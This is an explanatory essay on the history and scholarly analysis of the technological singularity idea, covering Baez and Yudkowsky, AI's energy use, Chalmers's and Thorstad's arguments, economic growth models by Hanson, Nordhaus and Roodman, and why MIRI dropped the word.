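One LessWrong reader assumed that Baez had praised the argument and gone back to his usual work. Baez replied that the interview had helped him decide not to do "environmentalism" in the customary sense. He wrote that it made sense for him to do something new, and that it should involve mathematics because he had spent 40 years getting good at it. He had accepted much of what Yudkowsky said about crowding and personal fit, but not Yudkowsky's view of the stakes. When another reader asked well-known people which charity should receive $100,000, Baez suggested Médecins Sans Frontières, which provides emergency medical care.

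In 2011 Baez called for "green" mathematics that would better describe ecosystems and the climate. This work often led him back to pure mathematics. According to Physics World, he wrote in 2016 that he felt "a bit guilty" about a long paper on crystals when he should have been developing mathematics to help the planet. In the talk *Mathematics in the 21st Century*, Baez (2021) described the climate crisis as part of a larger change, in which people realise that no physical quantity can grow exponentially forever on a finite Earth, a limit von Neumann had recognised in 1955.

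Wolchover (2026) reports in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* that more than 100 mathematicians have since joined Baez in applying category theory to practical problems. Baez helped develop StockFlow, software that lets specialists build separate models of parts of an epidemic and combine them. For example, one model might describe how people become infected and another how poverty affects their exposure. Epidemiologists have not yet widely adopted it. Category theorists have made no progress in climate science, partly because existing climate models work well enough that few researchers want to rebuild them.

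So Baez also found a neglected approach that was hard to turn into results. The most direct link to Yudkowsky's concerns came from Baez's colleagues. Two of the category theorists Wolchover interviewed work on Safeguarded AI, a project funded by the British government. They want to build precise models of systems such as power grids, so that an AI can practise on the models before anyone trusts it with the real systems.

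Baez now worries about AI too, but for different reasons than Yudkowsky. In the blog post *Interview with Micah Zarin* (June 2026), he complained that AI wastes energy, that companies hope to use it to lay people off, and that oligarchs use it to extract money from everyone. He thinks the real danger is that AI becomes "too evil", most likely because of the people, companies and governments behind it. Yudkowsky was more afraid of mistakes by well-meaning developers.

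### AI against climate change since 2023

In 2011 Yudkowsky had to explain why anyone should put AI ahead of the environment. Twelve years later Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists in AI, said that AI might be "more urgent" than climate change, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current systems, had just left Google. He didn't want to devalue climate change, which he also called a huge risk. But he said it was easy to recommend that people stop burning carbon, whereas for AI it was "not at all clear what you should do".

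Hinton's reason supports putting more researchers on AI, because finding an unknown remedy takes research, but it doesn't show that AI is the greater danger. A known remedy helps only if people use it, and most of the world's energy still comes from fossil fuels. Someone who is good at politics or engineering might therefore achieve more by working on climate change than on AI, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's emphasis on personal fit.

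Later that month Hinton and hundreds of other experts signed a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". The statement did not mention climate change. That October, Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton's biggest immediate worry was unemployment, which had also been Staniford's main fear.

In October 2024 an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, whether AI's energy needs were compatible with climate goals. According to ITPro, Schmidt answered that the world would miss the goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Elsayed-Ali (2025) compares this with a September 2024 essay in which Altman listed "fixing the climate" among AI's future triumphs. Meanwhile, Google's emissions had risen by 48%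 since 2019 and Microsoft's by 29% since 2020, largely because of data centres. In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus noted that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies.

This is close to the optimism that Baez doubted in 2011, and his question about timing still applies, because carbon dioxide released while people wait for a solution keeps warming the planet. Schmidt's own explanation also counts against the bet. If countries miss their goals because they are badly organised, a machine that invents better batteries would remove only part of the obstacle. Governments could also require data centres to pay for new clean power, so they don't have to choose between restricting AI and ignoring its emissions.

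### AI's electricity use

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours the world used that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The data centre figure includes non-AI work, such as storing photographs and processing payments. Data centres' electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, and this increase accounted for roughly a twelfth of the growth in world demand. In centres that focus on AI, use rose by 50%.

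The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But generating video, reasoning at length and acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer, and people increasingly use AI for these tasks.

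The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of the total from electricity generation. It also estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules of energy by then if companies adopted them widely. This is almost four times the electricity that data centres are expected to use in 2030, and about 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use. But if AI makes the economy grow faster, energy demand could rise by 1% to 4% in 2035 as a result, which might cancel the saving.

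These figures give little support to the fear that data centres will determine the climate's future or to Schmidt's hope that AI will rescue it, though they cover only known uses of AI and would not include the kind of breakthrough he has in mind. Data centres can have much larger effects locally, because they are concentrated in a few places and may raise electricity prices there. By March 2026, Schmidt (2026) was warning technology companies that if people believe a technology "is being built on their backs", the backlash is hard to reverse.

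### Is AI safety still neglected?

Yudkowsky's claim that practically no one is working on the problem is no longer true. Governments fund research on AI safety, and Yoshua Bengio, like Hinton a pioneer of neural networks, now directs research at LawZero, an AI safety organisation. If returns diminish as in the earlier example, going from ten researchers to a thousand cuts the value of adding one more by a factor of about a hundred, so someone choosing a career today can't simply repeat the argument from 2011.

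Other changes have the opposite effect. Researchers can now experiment on powerful AI systems, which makes the problem more tractable than when Yudkowsky had only theory to work with. The danger also looks closer. The field is still small compared with the industry whose products it studies. The largest technology companies made more than $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, much of it for data centres. A safety budget of $1 billion would be less than 0.25% of that.

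Bengio now faces a version of Baez's objection about timing. He hopes to build a safer kind of AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Some critics think the most capable systems are advancing so quickly, and are so expensive to match, that his alternative will arrive too late to matter.

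## Scholars define and test the claims, from 2008

Baez and Yudkowsky mostly argued about what people should do in case a singularity was coming, but few academics had examined whether one was coming. Chalmers complained in 2010 that the discussion had largely taken place on internet forums, in the popular media and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, and suspected that its speculative flavour had put academics off. An invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit had prompted him to work on the subject. By then a few economists, philosophers and computer scientists were writing versions of the idea precise enough to criticise.

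### Nine meanings and a shorter formula

Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. The last column shows which of Yudkowsky's three schools each one fits.

| Meaning | Claim | School |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. | Accelerating change |
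| Self-improving technology | Better technology makes it quicker to develop still better technology. | Accelerating change |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop. | Intelligence explosion |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates a smarter-than-human mind. | Intelligence explosion |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict. | Event horizon |
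| Phase transition | Life or society moves to a new form of organisation. | None |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings bigger rewards and more instability, until a crisis. | None |
| Inflexion point | Growth along an S-curve stops speeding up and starts to slow down. | None |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinite in a finite time. | None |

Sandberg traces the three main groupings to a comment by Bostrom in 1998, nine years before Yudkowsky's essay. Some scenarios fit the groupings only loosely. For example, a superintelligence could emerge without any feedback loop. In one of Sandberg's models, machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low level, and people hardly notice because they are bad at telling one unintelligent machine from another. It then crosses the fairly narrow human range and keeps going, so the change would look sudden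 even though nothing had accelerated.

A phase transition can happen without machines. The usual examples come from biology, such as the evolution of multicellular organisms. The Extropians defined the singularity as an inflexion point, a definition Modis's S-curve also implies. Some equations produce infinite progress, but Sandberg could think of only one person who might believe in it, the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted infinite information at the end of a collapsing universe.

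The idea of a complexity disaster draws partly on research about cities. A city with twice the population produces more than twice the wealth and inventions. In the growth equation that researchers derived from this pattern, a city grows towards infinite size until it runs short of resources and collapses, unless an innovation raises the limit. Larger cities need these innovations more often. If output rises with population to the power 1.15, for example, a city 100 times as large needs them twice as often.

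Sandberg adds that any of these singularities might be local or global, and might take hours or centuries. Two people can therefore agree on a definition and still expect very different events. Hanson and Yudkowsky had spent much of their 2008 debate on these questions.

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, the overview that opens a volume of essays, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) reduced the idea to three elements: the acceleration of some process, a discontinuity it causes in human history, and superintelligence, meaning minds far beyond ours. This is stricter than the Singularity Institute's definition, which required only the new kind of mind, and it excludes Sandberg's steadily improving machines.

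The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, adapts the formula into a checklist. Anyone who predicts a singularity should name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that this will lead to a discontinuity in history. Naming the quantity is the most useful part. Von Foerster's was population and Kurzweil's was computing power per dollar. Chalmers and Thorstad argue about intelligence, while economists have mostly studied output, which is easier to measure.

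### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers rewrote Good's paragraph as a series of premises, so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
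4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an effective ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades, so someone who rejects Yudkowsky's scenario of weeks or hours could still accept the whole argument.

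Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments. The first is that the brain seems to be a machine, and people will probably learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but would have been surprised to see it before 2040. Many forecasters now expect it before 2040, and the premise needs less defence than it did in 2010.

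The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Having children reliably creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that doing it better does not produce geniuses. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, since a more accurate simulation is only more like the original. Machine learning is what he calls an "extendible" method, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. AI has advanced mainly through machine learning, which makes the second premise more plausible.

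Most of the dispute is about the third premise. It relies on an assumption that Good left unstated and Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can design systems 10% better than the best that people can design. Its successor is then 21% above the human level, the next is 33% above, and the 49th machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as people.

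The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence, and only for one kind of AI system. Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. It requires some ability that helps its owner create systems with more of the same ability, and programming is an obvious candidate. That ability must also be connected to others that people care about, such as doing science or waging war, because an explosion in programming ability alone would be much less important.

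Chalmers concedes that if the thesis is true on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly be false on another. For example, a series of 10% gains becomes a series of equal steps on a logarithmic scale, and each equal step is a smaller percentage of the total than the last. He therefore limits the argument to scales that match our intuitive idea of intelligence, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

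Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, since people might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might decide not to build successors. He discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power would then get it first. Vinge had given the same reason in 1993.

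### Would anyone notice?

Chalmers treated a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as separate events that would reinforce each other. In a reply, Hutter asked who could observe either one. He imagined a society of software minds whose computers keep getting faster. Its members' experience would depend on how they used the extra computing power.

If everything inside speeds up equally, including the surroundings, nobody inside can tell. Hutter compares this to the reverse of falling into a black hole. An astronaut who falls in reaches the centre in a finite time by her own watch, but a distant observer would never see her cross the horizon.

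If they use the power to add more inhabitants, each individual stays as clever as before. The society might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear tendency for larger groups to make better decisions.

They could also give each mind more computing power without changing its surroundings. Each mind then has longer to think about everything it sees, which should improve its decisions. But it receives less new information for each hour of thought, and there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from the same evidence. This is the only case of the three in which an individual might notice becoming more intelligent.

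People outside an intelligence explosion would notice something, but they might not recognize it as intelligence. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. The inward kind might soon look like an odd physical process. The outward kind would compete with people for resources, and people would probably lose. The practical consequences could therefore be obvious even if it remained an open philosophical question whether "intelligence" had exploded.

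Hutter also asked whether intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses it clearly does, because no one can beat a player who never makes a mistake. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every possible game would take far too much computing. With Shane Legg, Hutter had proposed a general measure of intelligence, which averages how well an agent achieves its goals across all computable environments and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the highest belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer can run.

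A score I that can't exceed 1 can still be rescaled to show an explosion. Replacing I with 1/(1 − I) turns 0.9 into 10 and 0.99 into 100, and the result goes to infinity as I approaches 1. Hutter thinks this would usually be a trick of the scale, but a tiny difference in score could still decide which of two agents wins everything. The practical question is how far people are from the maximum. Hutter and Chalmers both doubt they are close. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the top.

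### Thorstad's objections and some replies

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may reach the human level. He objects to the assumption that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and finds that its supporters have offered very little.

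His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the easiest fish to catch go first, whoever is fishing. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. For computer chips, keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

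The chip figure weakens the case for an intelligence explosion less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that period, so each needed roughly 14% more research than the one before. If each doubling in Yudkowsky's speed calculation also takes 14% more work than the last, the total time rises from 4 years to about 4.7. The increase would have to be 100% to prevent the explosion. Thorstad is right that new ideas get harder to find, but in an intelligence explosion the capacity to do research grows with each advance.

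This reply assumes that chips twice as fast do twice as much research. One of Thorstad's other objections, about bottlenecks, also applies here. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and it is hard to believe that all of them could speed up a thousandfold. This argument against infinite speed is convincing, but research ten times faster would still produce a decade of progress in a year. Chalmers had already noted that limited gains in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion.

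Thorstad also points to physical and financial limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much energy goes through them, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. The economist William Nordhaus partly answers the point about energy in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, used about ten trillion times as much energy per calculation as a modern desktop machine, so growth in computing has not required equal growth in energy. Energy use per calculation can't fall forever, but nobody has shown that it must stop falling before machines are far more intelligent than people.

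The hardest objection to answer is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

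The choice of scale may again explain part of this. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers had conceded that his thesis would fail on some scales, and a critic can choose one of those. But to answer Thorstad, supporters still need a scale on which gains are proportionate and which also predicts how well a machine can design AI. They can't settle that by argument, and researchers have since begun to measure the returns to AI research directly.

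Thorstad persuasively criticizes the evidence Chalmers gave for proportionality. Chalmers had compared Turing with an average person and suggested that a small difference in design ability was enough for one to design a computer and the other nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also doesn't show a gain in design ability passing from one generation to the next, because Turing's machines could calculate but couldn't design other machines.

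He finds a similar problem in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which calculates how fast an AI improves by dividing the effort going into it by "recalcitrance", or how much effort each improvement takes. In one of the book's models, recalcitrance falls as the machine gets smarter, and its intelligence multiplies a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom justified the falling recalcitrance by supposing that capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but effort in the chip industry had increased enormously.

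Thorstad writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which goes further than his arguments do. They make infinite growth very unlikely and show that nobody had established the proportionality thesis, but they don't rule out a burst of self-improvement that produces gains of a few factors of ten before slowing down.

### Hanson's growth modes

Economists can avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by studying how fast the economy grows. Hanson had done this since the 1990s, and in 2008 he presented the idea to engineers in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. He divides economic history into three modes, each with a roughly constant doubling time far shorter than the one before. Sandberg reports a statistical fit to two million years of estimated world output, and Hutter quotes the rounder figures Hanson used later.

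| Growth mode | Doubling time in the 1998 fit | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year, which the world economy has never reached, so 15 years is the more realistic figure for industry.

By the later figures, farming made growth about 280 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. If a fourth mode sped up growth by a factor in that range, the economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson expected a doubling time of a month, or possibly a week. An economy that doubles every month becomes about 4,000 times larger in a year.

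This history fits none of the three schools very well. The growth rate stays almost constant for a long time and then jumps, whereas Kurzweil thinks growth accelerates steadily. Each jump takes less time than a single doubling in the previous mode. Hanson's is the only model in Sandberg's survey with several singularities in the past. Most of the farmers and factory workers who lived through them did not know they were happening.

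Dating the next jump is much harder. Hanson suggested that every mode might last for a similar number of doublings, which would put the next jump somewhere in the twenty-first century. Two million years of foraging contain about 9 doublings, and 10,000 years of farming contain about 11. At 15 years per doubling, industry would take 135 to 165 years to match them. It would end between 2035 and 2065 if it began in 1900, but it should have ended by 1965 if it began in 1800. The pattern may also be a coincidence, since it rests on only two completed modes.

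Hanson's better argument for the new growth rate doesn't depend on the pattern. In another model from 1998, he treats machine intelligence as an ordinary product whose price keeps falling. While computers are good only at tasks that help workers, they raise the demand for skilled labour. Once a machine can replace a worker and costs less, employers switch. Factories can build more machine workers as demand rises, whereas people take about twenty years to grow up, so the labour force no longer limits growth.

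The economy in this model grows at least ten times faster than today and doubles in months, even if technological progress does not speed up. Human wages fall along with the price of the machines, and whether people become richer or poorer depends on how much of the capital they still own. The transition takes only a few years. Staniford later had much the same fear about jobs, but his scenario did not include explosive growth.

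### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel Prize for his work on the economics of climate change, asked how an approaching singularity would appear in economic statistics. He used "singularity" to mean growth that keeps accelerating as information technology takes over production, and set the threshold at 20% a year.

Computers can improve enormously without having this effect, because the economy also needs labour, energy and materials. Nordhaus writes that consumers may love their iPhones but "cannot eat the electronic output". The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When information becomes 1% cheaper relative to other inputs, the elasticity is above 1 if producers respond by using over 1% more of it relative to those inputs. Information then takes a growing share of their spending. If they use less than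 1% more, its share shrinks.

The standard formula shows the difference. Suppose information and labour start out equally important, and information then becomes a million times more plentiful while labour stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 250,000 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite information would at most double output, because labour would limit production. This is the economic version of Thorstad's bottleneck. With an elasticity above 1, information can replace almost everything else. The economy then uses information capital, such as computers and software, to produce more of it, and growth speeds up.

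In Nordhaus's main simulation, the elasticity is 1.25 and the technology improves by 10% a year. Growth stays fairly ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Hanson noted in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. It accelerates because the economy increasingly depends on the part that improves fastest. Output is still finite at every date, as in Kurzweil's double exponential.

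Wage growth also accelerates, reaching 200% a year in year 80. Labour receives a tiny share of total income, but the total is enormous. Wages fall in Hanson's model because he assumes that a machine can replace a worker completely. In Nordhaus's simulation, people always remain at least slightly useful in a way machines are not, and they become scarcer relative to everything else. Much of the disagreement about AI's effect on wages is about which of these assumptions is right.

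Nordhaus ran six tests, mainly on American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital can replace labour with an elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive |
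| Productivity is surging in other industries, where unmeasured gains from computers would show up | Negative |

Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s and was down to about 1% a year between 2000 and 2014. Capital's share of income had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate it would reach 80%, roughly the share at which growth passes 20% in the simulation, in 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach that point, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

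He also checked whether consumers might speed up growth by spending more and more on whatever technology makes cheap. In American data on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929, the ones whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of spending over time. This slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Several of the six tests follow from the same mechanism, so they are not independent evidence. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reduced them to two. The commenter accepted both as evidence against a singularity soon, but still thought there was a meaningful chance of one. Nordhaus's dates are weaker than the tests because he extended the trends in straight lines, a method he admitted was primitive, even though the process in his own model starts slowly and then accelerates.

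A more serious problem is that the elasticity may change. The data describe computers that helped people with parts of their work. Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft whose crew falls from two pilots to one, which doubles output per pilot. Removing the last pilot makes output per pilot infinite. Statistics collected while every aircraft had a pilot may be a poor guide to what happens once aircraft fly without one. Some economists expect people to keep inventing new tasks for themselves as machines take over the old ones. Nordhaus thought this would no longer help once superintelligent machines could automate the new tasks faster than people invented them.

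So the tests are good evidence against a singularity that grows smoothly out of existing trends, as Kurzweil's does. Later data support this conclusion. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, finds that economic growth has stayed on trend. It attributes the two unusually good years, 2004 and 2021, to a housing bubble and the recovery from the pandemic. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil acknowledges that the missing productivity growth is a puzzle. But Sandberg had warned that historical data of this kind probably can't confirm or refute an intelligence explosion, because it would begin with a machine that didn't exist when the data were collected.

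### Roodman's infinity in 2047

The richest countries have grown steadily for two centuries, but the longer history of economic growth shows a very different pattern. In 2020 David Roodman, an economist then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. The growth rate in the model depends on the size of the economy and on random shocks, so the model produces a range of possible futures. Output becomes infinite in almost all of them, with a median date of 2047.

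In the economic theory behind the model, population and technology speed each other up, producing hyperbolic growth like that of the 1960 population formula. The economist Michael Kremer published a well-known version in 1993. Sandberg noted that growth theorists often choose equations that exclude this kind of explosion because they consider infinite knowledge in a finite time impossible. He thought this was a mistake, because a model can describe the present well even if it fails later.

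Roodman's model fits the past closely. Most data points are near the middle of the range it would have predicted from the earlier ones. Hanson had found that separate exponential modes fitted better than a simple hyperbola, so the same history can support either a smooth acceleration or a few sudden jumps. The data may not be good enough to decide between them. Nobody measured output in the ancient world, and the estimates are largely population figures multiplied by a guess at average income. To that extent, the model is fitted to population data, as the 1960 formula was.

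Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman does not claim that it will happen. When he added exhaustible natural resources to his model, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that the human system is unstable, and that economists who expect growth to settle down may be relying too heavily on the last two centuries. American output per person has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and population growth is slowing. Given those trends, it seems natural to expect world growth of 2.5% a year or less by the end of this century.

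The model doesn't explain what would drive future acceleration. The earlier feedback loop ended when population stopped growing in response to higher output. AI might restart it, as Alexander suggested, but nothing in the data from 10,000 BC to 2019 shows whether or when people will build machines that can do research, so the median of 2047 is not an independent forecast of AI.

People can check the prediction well before 2047. If world output follows a simple hyperbola that reaches infinity that year, its annual growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left, which gives 3.6% for 2019, 4.8% for 2026, 10% for 2037 and 50% for 2045. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year.

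## Why the word was dropped, 2006 to 2014

While academics were working out what "singularity" could mean, many of the people who most expected superintelligence stopped using the word. It had too many meanings, and it made them sound like a religious movement. In public, they mostly gave the first reason and only occasionally the second.

People were complaining about the word before it was dropped. By 2004 readers were commenting on a blog post called *We need a better word than "Singularity"*. In January 2006 one commenter wrote that if the singularity was as close as some people thought, little time was left to spread a new term.

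### Singularity University

Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, a promoter of private space flight, launched Singularity University in February 2009. Its aim, according to Scientific American's *Singularity University*, was to tackle "humanity's grand challenges". The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci (2010) reports in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that it was based at a NASA research park in California, received money from Google and several entrepreneurs, and used Kurzweil's books as textbooks. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme, which lasted nine weeks. Executives could take a ten-day course instead.

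The courses covered ten fields, including medicine, energy, law and finance. Diamandis promised executives a view of how new technologies might transform their companies over the next 5 to 10 years, while Kurzweil's date for the singularity was 36 years away. A manager could accept everything the university taught about cheap sensors or gene sequencing without considering a mind smarter than a human one. In practice the university used "singularity" for the modest form of accelerating change, while the Singularity Institute used it for the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Kurzweil had helped to found both the university and the institute's annual Summit, which probably made the two organisations harder to tell apart.

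### The sale of the Summit and the new name

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit, along with the Singularity Institute's brand and web domain, singularity.org. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, said that the meaning of "singularity" "has broadened" since 2000, when the institute began to study self-improving AI. The university planned a larger Summit based on the university's curriculum, with sessions on subjects such as entrepreneurship and design.

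The institute was also turning to research, and a famous word like "singularity" was less useful for hiring mathematicians than for attracting a conference audience. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had spent twelve years mainly building a movement and now had enough supporters to concentrate on research. A separate organisation took over its rationality training. Most of the money from the sale went into a fund for a "Friendly AI team", and four people had just spent a week at the institute's headquarters working on a mathematical problem related to Friendly AI.

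The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013, with its mission unchanged. MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to the change to avoid confusion with Singularity University, and that it had chosen the new name after some market research. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan".

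MIRI did not mention religion. The word "partisan" may reflect that kind of embarrassment, but researchers could also have ordinary reasons to dislike having a contested prediction in their institute's name. The institute had also already sold its brand, so it needed a new name whatever its staff thought of the old one. A LessWrong commenter on *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* was blunter, writing that the word had "pretty much lost its meaning".

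### Bostrom's choice of words

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) complained that people had used "singularity" confusedly in many senses, and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". (Millenarian movements expect a perfect age to begin soon, usually after a great upheaval.) Most of those meanings were irrelevant to his argument, so he wrote about an "intelligence explosion" and "machine superintelligence" instead.

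The narrower terms let Bostrom leave out claims he didn't need. He mentions Hanson's growth modes but gives the pattern little weight, and he thinks the case for taking superintelligence seriously doesn't depend on fitting curves. A reader who had rejected Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns would therefore still have to answer Bostrom's argument. This was easy to miss when both men's views were called "singularity".

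"Takeoff" also became a standard term for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The debate is mostly about how long it would take. In his book, Bostrom distinguishes fast takeoffs, lasting minutes to days, from moderate ones lasting months or years and slow ones lasting decades or longer.

The institute's 2012 newsletter describes a dispute of this kind, which people can have without agreeing on whether history contains a singularity. The writer Kevin Kelly had raised a version of the bottleneck objection, citing cell metabolism as a process that nobody can hurry. Michael Anissimov, the institute's media director, replied that smarter researchers would have better insights, break problems into parts and run far more experiments at once. Running experiments in parallel doesn't fully answer Kelly, since a thousand ten-year trials of a drug against ageing still take ten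 years, though better insight might make some of the trials unnecessary. Kelly's objection is much stronger for medicine than for software, where a test may take minutes.

Not everyone gave the word up. Singularity University and Kurzweil kept it, and the leaders of AI companies later brought it back.

### "The Rapture for nerds"

The "millenarian" aura that bothered Bostrom had been a joke since the 1990s. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", according to the science fiction encyclopedia's entry *Singularity*. The Rapture is when, some Christians believe, Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The nerds turn out to be right in the novel, but *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, considered MacLeod's phrase clearly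 dismissive. Some enthusiasts spoke of a "techno-rapture" themselves and expected it in about 2035, according to the Long Now Foundation.

Geraci (2008) turned the joke into a serious argument. *Apocalyptic AI* identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci found all three in popular books about robotics and AI, above all those of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and he developed the comparison in a 2010 book with the same main title. The table lists the parallels as he describes them in his 2010 article.

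| | Ancient apocalyptic writers | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| The corrupt present | Evil forces make good people suffer. | Bodies make people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. |
| The imminent break | God will soon defeat evil and set up a new kingdom. | Machine intelligence will soon race past ours. |
| New bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies. | People copy their minds into machines. |
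| The dead | God raises them. | Computers recreate their personalities. |
| Why it must happen | It is part of God's plan. | Evolution and technology lead there inevitably. |

The parallels are close, and Kurzweil himself wrote of a "spiritual quest". They also suggest a motive, since someone afraid of dying has a reason to believe that a technology will abolish death and will arrive in time. If that motive and a cultural inheritance are enough to explain why people believe in the singularity, the number of believers, however intelligent they are, is not much evidence that it is coming.

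Geraci supports the point about inheritance by comparing the West with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhism let people treat robots as part of the sacred world without expecting anyone to escape from the body. In the early days of industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when the machines entered a factory. The comparison is reasonable evidence that religious background influences which futures people imagine, but it covers only two cultures, which differ in many other ways.

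Geraci was mainly interested in influence. He noted that a US congressional committee had discussed the singularity in a 2007 report on nanotechnology, and that 30% of the robot enthusiasts in his survey had read at least one book of this kind. He thought the public should be able to debate the religious content of such books whether or not their predictions were accurate.

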